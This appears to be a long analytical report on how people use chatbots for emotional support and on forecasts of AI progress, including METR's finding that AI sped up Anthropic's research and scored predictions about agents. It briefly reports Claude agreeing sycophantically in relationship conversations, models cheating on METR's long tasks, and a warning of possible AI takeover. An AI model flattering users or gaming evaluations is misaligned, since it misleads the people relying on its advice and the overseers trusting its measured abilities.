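Open Minds' *More Than Half Of Survey Respondents Use AI To Help Manage Stress* reports a far higher figure from a survey for George Mason University, in which 53.6% of 507 adults said they used chatbots to help manage stress, anxiety or other mental health needs. That is hard to reconcile with Pew's finding, two months later, that only 49% of adults used chatbots at all. The George Mason sample may have contained unusually many chatbot users. "Managing stress" is also broad, and could cover asking for a breathing exercise or a plan for a busy week.

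Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026) covered younger children as well. It found that 37% of AI users aged 9 to 17 had discussed their feelings or personal problems with AI, or about 32% of all children that age. But only 5% of all children said they would take such a problem to a chatbot first, while 56% would go to a trusted adult and 32% to a friend.

| Who answered | What the question was about | Share of the whole group |
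| --- | --- | --- |
| 1,060 US teenagers, April and May 2025 | Ever interacting with an AI companion | 72% |
| The same teenagers | Using or viewing one as a friend or best friend | 9% |
| US teenagers, September and October 2025 | Emotional support or advice from chatbots | 12% |
| 507 US adults, December 2025 | Chatbots for stress, anxiety or other mental health needs | 53.6% |
| 5,119 US adults, February 2026 | Emotional support or advice from chatbots | 10% |
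| The same adults | Companionship from chatbots | 4% |
| 1,204 US children aged 9 to 17, March 2026 | Discussing feelings or personal problems with AI | about 32% |

### What people type

Companies can count conversations rather than rely on people's memory of them. In a 2025 study, Anthropic used software to sort about 4.5 million Claude conversations without staff reading them. It classed 2.9% as affective, meaning the person had an emotional or psychological need, and most of those were requests for coaching or advice about other people. Companionship and role-play together made up less than 0.5% of conversations.

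*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) used a model to classify one message from each of about 1.1 million sampled conversations. Relationships and personal reflection accounted for 1.9% of messages, and games and role-play for 0.4%. ChatGPT's consumer users sent about 2.6 billion messages a day in June 2025, so 1.9% would be roughly 50 million a day.

Both studies probably miss some companionship use. Neither covers Replika or Character.AI, which people use specifically for companionship, and Anthropic trains Claude to discourage romantic and sexual role-play. Claude is for adults only, and Chatterji and colleagues excluded users who gave their age as under 18. They also excluded deleted conversations and users who had opted out of having their messages used for training. People who confide in a chatbot may have more reason than most to delete conversations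 or opt out. Counting conversations rather than messages also gives a three-hour conversation about loneliness the same weight as a request for a synonym.

Newer log studies use other categories. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) took one conversation each from about 639,000 users and found that roughly 6% were asking what they should do in their own lives. More than half of these conversations were about health or careers, so the 6% doesn't show that emotional use had doubled since 2025. Only 12% of the guidance conversations, or about 0.7% of the whole sample, were about relationships, and someone who asks how to talk to a crush wants advice rather than company.

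OpenAI now updates its usage data regularly, and *Signals individual data* (2026) runs to September 2026. One of its categories, "expressing", covers messages in which users share views or feelings without wanting information or action. These made up about 11% of messages in the 2025 paper, but the category is a poor measure of companionship because it would include a complaint about the weather.

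### Many people, few messages

A survey counts a person who has sought comfort once in the same way as one who does so every night. A log study counts the messages, most of which are about something else. The two kinds of figure are related by

share of messages = u × c / n

where u is the share of users who ever use a chatbot for the purpose, c is the number of such messages each of them sends in a month, and n is the number of messages of all kinds that the average user sends in a month.

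In July 2025, 700 million people were sending ChatGPT 18 billion messages a week, or about 110 per person per month. If 20% of them sought emotional support, as Pew found among American chatbot users, each would need to send only about ten such messages a month, or one short conversation, to produce the 1.9% share found in the logs (0.20 × 10.5 / 110 ≈ 0.019). The calculation mixes American adults with users worldwide, but it shows that the survey and log figures are compatible.

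OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that 0.15% of weekly users, but only 0.03% of messages, showed possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. Platformer calculated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's more than 800 million weekly users is 1.2 million people.

That total is less certain than it looks, because detectors of rare behaviour raise many false alarms. Suppose 0.05% of users were attached to ChatGPT and the detector found them all, but also flagged one in a thousand of the other users. It would flag about 0.15% of users, two thirds of them wrongly. OpenAI acknowledges that it has to accept some false positives to catch enough of the real cases. The detector may also miss people, so the true number could be higher or lower.

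### Does it make people lonelier?

Researchers at OpenAI and MIT ran a four-week trial with 981 adults who agreed to use ChatGPT every day. The researchers randomly assigned each person to use text or one of two voice styles, and to have personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations. The New York Times' *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* reports that voice made no difference, and that the people who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average.

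The finding about voice is the stronger of the two because the trial assigned modes at random. With about 327 people in each mode, though, it could easily have missed a difference much smaller than a fifth of a standard deviation. Participants chose how much to use ChatGPT beyond the daily minimum, so the trial can't determine whether heavy use made some of them lonelier or lonely people used it more. It also had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show whether using one is better or worse than not using one.

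Children's answers in the 2026 Common Sense survey suggest that loneliness leads some people to chatbots. Of the children who often felt lonely, 14% would take a personal problem to a chatbot first, compared with 3% of those who hardly ever or never felt lonely. Among daily AI users, 54% felt lonely at least some of the time, compared with 33% of children who used AI less than once a month or never. But AI use in the survey includes reading the summaries in Google's search results, which is unlikely to cause loneliness.

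Most adults who use chatbots notice little effect on their loneliness or relationships. In Verasight's *For many users, AI chatbots don't affect loneliness* (2026), a survey of 496 Americans, 10% said that chatbots had made them less lonely and 5% said lonelier. Excluding the 40% who had never used one, those shares rise to about 17% and 8%, and three quarters of users reported no change. When Pew asked adult chatbot users about their relationships with other people, 13% said chatbots helped, 15% said they hurt and 72% said neither.

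People are more pessimistic about how chatbots affect others than about how chatbots affect them. Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam (2026) found in *Do Americans think chatbots help or hurt people using them for loneliness* that 39% of US adults think chatbots do more to hurt people who use them for loneliness, while 19% think they do more to help. Among adults under 30, who use chatbots for support more than older people do, 49% chose "hurt". Both these answers and Verasight's could be accurate, because Verasight asked about people's own experience, while these respondents may have been thinking of news stories about the worst cases.

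A trial that measures average effects can also miss rare, serious harm. If 0.15% of users become heavily attached, a trial of 981 people would include, on average, one or two of them. It could therefore find no average effect on loneliness even if a million people worldwide were seriously harmed. To study that group, researchers would have to recruit heavy users directly or follow a far larger sample.

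A survey of teenagers gives some evidence on whether companions replace friends. Among those who had used companions, 80% spent more time with friends than with companions, and 6% spent more time with companions. A third had taken something important or serious to a companion instead of a person, though half of these had done so only once or twice. The survey didn't follow the same teenagers over time, so it can't show whether their friendships were changing.

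### What better models would and wouldn't change

Memory lets a companion ask how yesterday's interview went, natural speech lets a user talk to it while cooking, and a consistent character keeps a shy companion shy from one day to the next. Better models should improve all three and make companions more convincing, but that doesn't mean many more people would want one. In the 2025 teenage survey, 67% found conversations with companions less satisfying than those with friends, while in Pew's survey, 60% of adult non-users gave lack of interest as a major reason for not using chatbots. Better memory might win over some of those teenagers but few of the uninterested adults.

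Developers' choices about behaviour can matter as much as capability. Fewer than one in a thousand Claude conversations in 2025 involved romantic or sexual role-play, which Anthropic attributes to Claude's training rather than to any inability. OpenAI has trained ChatGPT to encourage users to keep up their human relationships if they prefer the chatbot to people. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that an update had cut responses that broke its guidelines on emotional reliance by about 80%, though it both wrote the guidelines and counted the violations. Clinicians who compared the new model with the older GPT-4o on difficult conversations found 42% fewer undesirable answers from the new model.

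Developers also decide how readily a chatbot agrees with its user. In Anthropic's 2026 study, Claude was sycophantic in 25% of conversations about relationships, compared with 9% of all conversations in which people asked for guidance. For example, it would agree that a user's partner was in the wrong after hearing only the user's side. Anthropic then trained Claude Opus 4.7 on invented relationship problems, and in tests it was sycophantic about half as often as the previous model. A company that wanted people to stay longer could use the same methods to make a chatbot more sycophantic.

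Price also affects how many people use AI companions, particularly among teenagers. Someone who talks to a companion for two hours a night uses much more computing than someone who asks for a recipe. As computing costs fall, companies can give away features, such as memory, that they once kept for subscribers.

Laws and age limits could reduce use. The Nightly's *ChatGPT’s most searched* reported that in September 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, to hand over information about chatbots that act as companions. California passed a law the next month that took effect in January 2026. It allows companion services to remain available but requires them to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, and to remind users they know to be minors to take a break at least every three hours.

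Character.AI went further and stopped offering open-ended chats to under-18s in November 2025. Both 2025 surveys of teenagers were done before that, so their figures may no longer describe what teenagers do. How much an age limit reduces use depends on how well a company checks ages. Robb and Mann found that companion services for adults only asked users how old they were, which a 14-year-old can get around by entering a different year of birth. Teenagers who lose access to a companion app can also turn to a general chatbot. If they give their real age there, a log study like that of Chatterji and colleagues will exclude them.

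## How forecasters get from a trend to a date

A trend alone gives no date for any event in the world. METR's extrapolation reaches 200-hour software tasks in July 2027, but someone who wants to know when AI could replace a team of programmers needs more assumptions. They concern how growth will continue, what the job requires and how well test results carry over to it. Written out, the usual argument has four premises:

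1. A measured ability has been growing at a steady rate.
2. The rate will hold or rise.
3. A known level of the ability is enough for the milestone.
4. Systems that reach this level on tests will also reach it in use.

METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* fits most of this into one sentence: if recent trends hold, AI agents may match human researchers at difficult projects lasting months in under a decade. A forecaster who uses time horizons calculates

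months to wait = D × log₂(L / H)

where H is the present horizon, L is the horizon that the milestone requires and D is the doubling time. Evidence about growth sets D, and a judgement about the job sets L. If agents do worse at work than on tests, H is too high and the milestone comes later.

### Which part of the past to extend

METR's own series is the best support for steady growth, but the growth rate depends on which starting date is used. Greenblatt's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (August 2025) put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. Five more doublings would take almost three years at 210 days each, but less than two at 135. Two forecasters can therefore extend the same chart and reach dates about a year apart only because they measured the trend over different past periods.

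### Anthropic's faster pace

The strongest evidence that the rate may rise comes from a METR study inside Anthropic. From August to October 2026, METR staff equal to about two and a half full-time people spent eleven weeks examining internal data and holding about fifteen interviews to estimate how much AI was speeding up the company's research (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). Most of the team judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (Brinsa, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, 2026). The team added that 1.3 times or 3 times wouldn't have surprised it.

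The public part of the evidence uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI designed to compare models across many benchmarks. It works much like the school-testing method that Nguyen and Fithian applied to METR's tasks. Each model gets a capability score C, and each benchmark gets a difficulty B and a slope a. A computer chooses these values so that the formula

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − B)))

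comes as close as possible to the recorded results. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. On any one benchmark, going from 90% to 95% adds about as much to C as going from 50% to 68%, so the index doesn't flatten near the top as percentages do. Researchers can also compare two models that never took the same test, provided other models link the tests they did take. The drawback is that once scores are high, a few hard or faulty questions carry a lot of weight, and METR notes that Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated.

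On Anthropic's version of the index, scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before. The 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8 covers only the error in each model's score. Brinsa explains that other assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed give anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and that most of them fit the data about equally well. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that adding other companies' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR suggests two explanations for the drop. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make the later climb look too steep, or Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'.

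The shape of the increase matters as much as its size, because a forecaster can extend a steeper slope but not a single jump. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) accepts that the public models alone could fit one jump, when Anthropic introduced its larger Claude Mythos tier, with no other change of pace. Scores for unreleased models make that reading untenable, but a jump combined with a steeper slope is still possible. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) redraws METR's graph with a jump at Mythos and finds that the slope afterwards is 1.6 to 1.7 times the earlier one. On that reading, some of the past year's progress came from a step that Anthropic can't repeat every year. Steady growth in the index corresponds to exponential growth in time horizons, so a slope 1.6 times as steep would cut a seven-month doubling time to a little over four months, and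 a doubled slope would cut it to three and a half.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI now accounts for about 80% of the acceleration, though other factors probably played a large part in late 2025. One researcher told METR that colleagues used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up and now try far more ideas. Another said hiring was probably the biggest factor. Anthropic's staff had no consensus.

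Outsiders can't check most of this, because Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic's public statements had also lagged behind its private estimates. In August it announced that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2", while in the private version of the same report its central estimate was just under 2 and it considered a higher figure plausible. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considers it plausible that the models of mid-July had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. METR's access makes its judgement worth more than an outsider's reading of the public graph, but for now a forecaster who relies on the doubling is trusting METR more than the published data.

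### How much faster the researchers must be

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more than that, as *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains. Capability depends on training compute multiplied by what Anthropic calls compute multipliers, which are better algorithms that get more out of the same chips. Growth in training compute hasn't sped up, so the multipliers must account for all the extra progress. If they used to account for a share s of the growth, they must now grow 1 + 1/s times as fast, which is 3 times as fast if the share was one half and 2.5 times if it was two thirds. Cotra gives the same range, then widens it to between 2 and 3 because the size and cause of the acceleration are uncertain. Cotra works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence.

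Finding new multipliers takes experiments as well as labour. Cotra assumes the two matter equally, so with fixed computing power for experiments, output grows only as the square root of labour. Researchers would then have to work 4 to 9 times as fast. They also make the easiest discoveries first, so keeping up the new pace takes more labour each month, and Cotra settles on a speed-up of about 10. If this keeps compounding, her "naive extrapolation" gives superintelligence (AI far better than people at nearly everything) within a year.

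The result depends heavily on the assumption that output grows as the square root of labour. If output grew as labour to the power 0.7, the required speed-up would be 2.7 to 4.8 times instead of 4 to 9, while a power of 0.3 would raise it to 10 to 39. The result also depends on progress having doubled in speed. If progress had sped up only 1.4 times, as in the analysis that includes other companies, the same steps would require researchers to work roughly three times as fast.

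Direct estimates of the speed-up are inconclusive. In informal Slack polls, Anthropic staff said that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster. Cotra finds this surprisingly close to her own figure, but METR treats it as very loose evidence. Anthropic also reported that its staff merged 8 times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026) infers from standard economic models that, if the code was as good as before, coding agents alone more than doubled a researcher's output. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree, and Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* concedes that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Participants in METR's (2026) survey reported a median speed-up of 3 times but said their work was only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. People can finish tasks much faster without producing much more of value,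 so a forecaster who uses speed in a formula meant for useful output will predict too early a date.

### Whether faster research keeps getting faster

In *Updates from METR report*, Tom Davidson (2026), who studies how AI might accelerate its own development, takes METR's report as strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research. He finds only moderate evidence that progress will then keep accelerating until it produces superintelligence. Readers of the report tend to treat these two conclusions as one.

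The second conclusion depends on a feedback loop in which better models supply more research labour, more labour produces more research, and more research produces better models. Suppose the first round of the loop takes six months. If each later round takes 80% as long as the one before, an unlimited number of rounds fit into 30 months. If each takes 120% as long, progress slows even with AI doing all the work. Davidson thinks the report shows that better models add much more labour than he had assumed. The report also rules out the view that labour can't help without more computing power, since progress doubled without faster growth in training compute. But a shortage of computing power for experiments could still limit progress later, and he concludes that it could "go either way". Even without a self-sustaining loop, he expects full automation to make progress two to three times as fast.

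The strongest case for a slower rate comes from computing power. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* estimated that the capacity of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. On a logarithmic scale, which suits exponential trends, that is about half the earlier speed. If computing power supplied half of all progress and nothing else changed, progress would slow by about a quarter. But global chip sales don't directly measure the computing power used in one company's training runs, and a leading developer can keep growing faster for a while by taking a larger share of the chips. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) expected growth in both training compute and human research staff to slow, although both expect very rapid progress overall.

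In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) suspects that more computing power for experiments drove much of Anthropic's acceleration. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but a company can run many more small experiments without growing its main training runs any faster. If Tadepalli is right, the new pace depends on continuing to buy chips, and the feedback loop is weaker than Cotra's calculation implies.

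Ege Erdil, a researcher who expects a longer wait, made a broader version of this argument on Patel's podcast in 2025. He argued that progress needs computing power and data from many parts of the economy as well as clever research, so a vast number of AI researchers would spend much of their time waiting for results. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a debate that Patel published in November 2026, Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. His median date for full automation was 2040.

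Forecasts of near dates depend little on whether the doubling time stays constant. At METR's doubling time of 3.6 months, two more doublings take 7.2 months, and making each doubling 10% shorter or longer than the last changes this by less than two weeks. Ten doublings take 36 months at a constant rate, but about 23 months if each is 10% shorter than the last and 57 if each is 10% longer. METR's report gives fairly good evidence that progress at one company sped up, but the earliest forecast dates depend on progress continuing to speed up, which one year of data can't establish.

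### A week or a month, half the time or four times in five

Even forecasters who agree on the rate must decide what task length and success rate a milestone requires. The following table starts from a horizon of 40 hours at 50% success on 20 November 2026. It uses 167 working hours for a month, 2,000 for a year, and the typical slope of 0.6.

| What the agent must finish | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 7 months |
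| --- | --- | --- |
| One-week tasks, 50% of the time | November 2026 | November 2026 |
| One-week tasks, 80% of the time | late July 2027 | late March 2028 |
| One-month tasks, 50% of the time | early July 2027 | early February 2028 |
| One-month tasks, 80% of the time | mid-March 2028 | early June 2029 |
| One-year tasks, 80% of the time | early April 2029 | July 2031 |

Requiring month-long tasks instead of week-long ones, and 80% success instead of 50%, delays the date by 16 months at the fast rate and by more than two and a half years at the slow one. No measurement can settle which row represents the ability to do a programmer's job. The lower rows are probably more relevant to someone who needs finished work with little checking, while a manager who reviews everything might already find an agent at the top row's level useful.

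### How the AI Futures Project chooses its threshold

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, has tried several ways to choose this threshold. Its model first forecasts an Automated Coder, the point at which a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The original version relied on an estimate of the time horizon such a system would need. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, April 2026) reported that Daniel Kokotajlo had cut the horizon he required from three years to one, at 80% success, because he found Claude Opus 4.6 so impressive. He had also shortened his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. His median forecast moved from late 2029 to mid-2028.

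That median, mid-2028, was earlier than a constant doubling time would give. Opus 4.6 had an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes, and going from there to a working year takes 10.7 doublings. At 4 months each, that would take 43 months, until autumn 2029. The earlier median therefore depended on growth speeding up.

By August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, described the time-horizon method as having "huge weaknesses". They weren't sure that any finite horizon corresponded to an Automated Coder, and forecasters disagreed strongly about how much the trend should bend upwards. They now prefer to extend coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. The simple version assumes that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially:

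months to wait = D × log₂((U* − 1) / (U − 1))

where U is the present uplift, U* is the uplift that an Automated Coder would provide, and D is the doubling time of uplift minus 1. Kokotajlo's median values were an uplift of 2 today, 20 for an Automated Coder, and a doubling time of 5 months. This takes 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months, which gives May 2028.

Raising the threshold from 20 to 32, the full model's median value, delays the date by less than four months. The date depends far more on the present uplift. An uplift of 4, the figure from Anthropic's staff survey, would bring the date forward to September 2027, while an uplift of 1.2, the top of the range METR measured in its developer study, would push it back to May 2029. The group has therefore replaced an argument about what the milestone requires with one about how much AI helps today, which researchers can at least measure.

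Three forecasters using the same model still reached different dates for the same milestone, an Automated Coder. In August, Kokotajlo's median was November 2027, Brendan Halstead's was January 2029 and Eli Lifland's was January 2030. Kokotajlo gave a 90% chance that it would arrive by April 2030, while Lifland's date for the same probability was October 2070.

METR's report changed the forecasts within a week. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) estimated that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of the model had put the chance of so large a speedup by November below 4%. The update moved on to a harder milestone, the Superhuman AI Researcher, which is roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. All the update's authors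 now think this will probably happen in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow development. They give a 35% to 65% chance that AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks will arrive before 2028.

The forecasters reached those dates in several ways. When they extended recent growth in research taste, the ability to choose which experiments are worth running, they got July or September 2027. Extending Anthropic's figures for the share of its work done by AI gave late 2027, and extending workers' estimates of how much AI helps them gave mid-2028. When they kept only the full model's simulated futures in which AI speeds up progress by 1.7 times in November 2026, the median date was February 2027.

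Most of these methods use Anthropic's data, and several depend on METR's interpretation of it, so their agreement is less reassuring than it looks. The filtering is also questionable. When a result happens that a model gave less than a 4% chance, the simulations that match it may be correct, or the model may have an error that affects all of them. Lifland and colleagues looked for the cause of the surprise but couldn't reach strong conclusions. They also found that adding a requirement for a factor of 1.2 in May 2026 made the predicted date later.

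### From tests to paying customers

Agents' success on real work seems to grow at a similar rate to their success on tests, but from a lower level, which is the best support for assuming that test results carry over. At OpenAI, success on real work lagged test results by a little over 14 months. A lag of that length would move the forecast date for agents completing one-month tasks 80% of the time from March 2028 to May 2029.

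A fixed delay works only if progress carries over to all of the work, and Tadepalli doubts that it does for the largest claims. METR's report concerns the automation of AI research. Getting from there to AI that outperforms experts in law or teaching may require data from those fields, and having excellent AI researchers may not help companies collect it any faster. The AI Futures model treats that step as one more research milestone. Someone who rejects that assumption can accept every number in METR's report and still forecast a late date for superintelligence.

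Forecasters can avoid part of the problem by extrapolating a measure of use, such as revenue, because customers pay for help with their work regardless of benchmark scores. The AI Futures Project adopted revenue extrapolation as its third method in August. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, found that the leading companies' combined revenue, excluding Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025, and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026.

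That apparent acceleration could come from adding together companies that grow at different rates. Todd notes that OpenAI had been growing 3- to 4-fold a year and Anthropic tenfold. Suppose one company earns 10 and grows 3.5-fold a year, while another earns 1 and grows tenfold. Their total grows 4.1-fold in the first year, 4.9-fold in the second and 6.4-fold in the third, although neither company's growth rate has changed. The total's growth rate keeps rising until the faster company makes up nearly all of it, then levels off near tenfold. Any trend line that combines companies or kinds of task growing at different rates can bend upwards in the same way.

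### The same date for different things

Many forecasts that seem to disagree are about different milestones. DeepMind co-founders Shane Legg and Demis Hassabis, for example, use the term artificial general intelligence (AGI) differently. Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* reported Legg's provisional estimate in November 2026. By minimal AGI, he means roughly an AI that can do the mental tasks people typically can. The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* reported in October that Hassabis expects AGI within two to three years, meaning a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. He has proposed testing for this by training an AI only on what people knew in 1911 and seeing whether it can derive general relativity. Almost nobody could do that, so a system might meet Legg's definition years before it passed Hassabis's test.

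Patel wrote in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026) that earlier in the year he would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. He now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030, largely because AI advanced so quickly in mathematics.

The latest dates come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026). The institute asked AI experts and superforecasters (people with an outstanding record in forecasting tournaments) about AI that beats 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation.

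| Forecaster | What has to happen | Answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lifland and colleagues | A company would choose AI researchers alone over the best human team without AI | probably in 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues | AI is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks | 35% to 65% before 2028 |
| Legg | "Minimal AGI" | 65% before 2028 |
| Hassabis | AI has the full range of human cognitive abilities | within 2 to 3 years of October 2026 |
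| Patel | AI matches the best experts in every field | by 2030 |
| Erdil | Full automation | median 2040 |
| Superforecasters | AI beats 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | median 2047, if this century |
| AI experts | The same | median 2050, if this century |

The word "every" can add many years to a forecast. Suppose AI overtakes professionals in a typical occupation in 2030, and the dates for 200 occupations vary independently with a standard deviation of five years. AI would overtake professionals in 95% of the occupations by about 2038, but in the last one around 2044. A panel could expect AI to transform most office work within a few years and still give a median in the late 2040s for AI overtaking professionals in every occupation.

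The condition "if this century" makes the medians earlier. If a forecaster sees a 20% chance that AI won't reach the milestone by 2100, the date they give is the one by which they think it has only a 40% chance of doing so. The AI Futures forecasts are instead conditional on nobody deliberately slowing development, so they are too early for anyone who expects a treaty or a pause.

Definitions explain only part of the gap. The institute asked its panel about AI that beats good professionals, while Lifland and colleagues describe AI that beats the very best experts at virtually all tasks. Such a system would come close to meeting the panel's standard, yet Lifland and colleagues give it roughly even odds of arriving before 2028, about two decades before the panel's medians. Some of that difference may arise because the institute polled its panel in April and May, before METR's report and most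 of the year's advances in mathematics. Much of the rest is probably a real disagreement about whether automated AI research would quickly lead to AI that can do everything else.

Some of the most alarming forecasts predict when an event will happen rather than when AI will gain a capability. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training models on human feedback, as warning of a potential AI takeover within 6 to 12 months. The timing of a takeover would depend on how AI systems behave and who controls them, as well as on how capable they are.

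### Few dates for images, speech or personal assistants

None of the milestones in the table mentions images, speech or knowledge of a particular user. A Superhuman AI Researcher could work almost entirely in text and code and still miscount the rings in a picture. The broader definitions only imply these other abilities. "Every mainly non-physical occupation" covers film editors, who need to understand video, and personal secretaries, who need to learn what one employer wants, but a single date for all occupations doesn't forecast either skill separately. Patel's test of an AI video editor that understands a channel after six months is a rare exception because it requires both.

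There is enough data on computer use to try the same calculation as for software. Claude Fable 5.1's score in September 2026 implied a horizon of about 65 minutes. Reaching a horizon of a 40-hour week would take 5.2 more doublings, which at 3.6 months each gives the spring of 2028. The 65-minute estimate is rough, and the 3.6-month doubling time is the one for software.

Forecasters can't get a date for personalisation by extending the fall in ChatGPT's memory errors, because nobody has established what error rate would make ChatGPT as useful as a human assistant who has worked with the same person for a year.

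## How earlier forecasts and promises turned out

The deadlines for many forecasts and promises about agents, multimodal models and personal assistants have now passed. Judging each one fairly requires its wording, its deadline and a test that supporters and sceptics would both accept. Forecasts of benchmark results usually include all three, but company leaders' promises often lack the test, so people can still argue about whether they came true.

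### Forecasts of the time horizon

In January 2026, Cotra forecast the longest 50% time horizon that METR would report by 31 December. The record was then 4 hours 49 minutes. Her median was 24 hours, with a 20% chance of less than 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than about 40. By March, after METR had estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at roughly 12 hours, Cotra considered her forecast much too conservative. Opus 4.6 had solved, at least once, 14 of the 19 software tasks longer than 8 hours, and she guessed that horizons would pass 100 hours by the end of the year.

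For several months, nobody could check Cotra's forecasts, because from May METR called any measurement above 16 hours unreliable. Its June figure for GPT-5.6 Sol was either 11 hours or more than 270, depending on how it treated cheating. Using longer tasks, METR measured recent models at about 40 hours in November. Cotra's January median was therefore too low, and 24-hour tasks came earlier than she expected. She was right to raise her forecast in March, but she probably raised it too far, because horizons will be at about 52 hours on 31 December, half of her March guess, if they keep doubling every 3.6 months.

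Progress on the Epoch Capabilities Index in 2026 has roughly matched her January forecast, whereas progress on the other measure was faster than she expected. She expected the top index score to rise from 154 to 169 during the year. GPT-6 Astra, released in September, scored 166, which is close to what steady growth at the earlier rate would have given.

A LessWrong post from early 2026 forecast that horizon growth would begin to slow that year and return to doubling every seven months in 2027. The slowdown hasn't yet appeared. Between Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025 and GPT-6 Astra ten months later, the best horizon rose from 5 hours 20 minutes to about 40 hours. At seven months per doubling, it would have reached only 14 hours.

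Other, weaker evidence points the same way. METR (2026) evaluated Claude Mythos 5 in June and judged it roughly on trend, though the evaluation's 38 hard tasks were too few to establish an upper limit on its ability. Malo, Yu and Qiu (2026), in *The Customer Is the Builder*, calculated from METR's data that horizons had doubled about every 129 days since 2023, close to METR's January figure of 131. However, a slowdown in the last few months would barely change a trend fitted to almost four years of models, and the part of the forecast about 2027 cannot yet be checked.

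The *AI 2027* scenario, published in April 2025, made numerical predictions that its creators later checked. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo found that quantitative measures had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace, while most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule. They had expected the best score on SWE-bench Verified to rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the $18 billion they had predicted.

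The accuracy of their time-horizon forecast depends on which version is used. The graph they first published showed an 80% horizon of 4 hours at the end of 2025. In August 2025, a commenter in tdo's thread cited GPT-5's 25-minute horizon as strong evidence against the forecast. Lifland and Kokotajlo later explained that the graph contained an error. Horizons had grown at 0.66 times the pace of the published curve but 1.04 times the pace of a corrected one.

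Even on the corrected curve, the 80% horizon reaches about three working weeks by the end of 2026. Assuming the typical slope, a 50% horizon of 40 hours corresponds to about 8 hours at 80%, a fifteenth of the predicted length. At the latest doubling time, closing the gap would take about 14 months. The scenario has done better on how much AI speeds up AI research. It predicted a factor of 1.9 by the end of 2026, and Lifland and colleagues estimated 1.7 in November.

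### Agents in the workforce

Sam Altman's best-known prediction about agents comes from a January 2025 blog post. According to NDTV's *AI Agents In Workforce This Year* (2025), he wrote that "we may see the first AI agents 'join the workforce'" during 2025, with a real effect on what companies produced. The word "may" makes the prediction true whatever happened, so it is more useful to score it as if he had written "will".

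The first half came true on time in one occupation, programming. By September 2025, Anthropic's Claude Code was bringing in more than $500 million a year, and its use had grown more than tenfold in three months. There was much less evidence of it outside programming. Lifland and Kokotajlo had predicted that assistants for tasks such as ordering a burrito would "struggle to get widespread usage" in 2025, and they graded it correct.

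The second half, about company output, was late at best. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, published in August, found that the share of companies reporting any effect of AI on operating profit was unchanged at 37%. Malo and colleagues looked at whether companies were replacing purchased software with tools built by coding agents. In a McKinsey survey of 1,719 people, 32% said their organisation had skipped at least one software purchase because of such tools. Yet purchased software's share of US investment rose, so any substitution was too small to reverse the wider trend.

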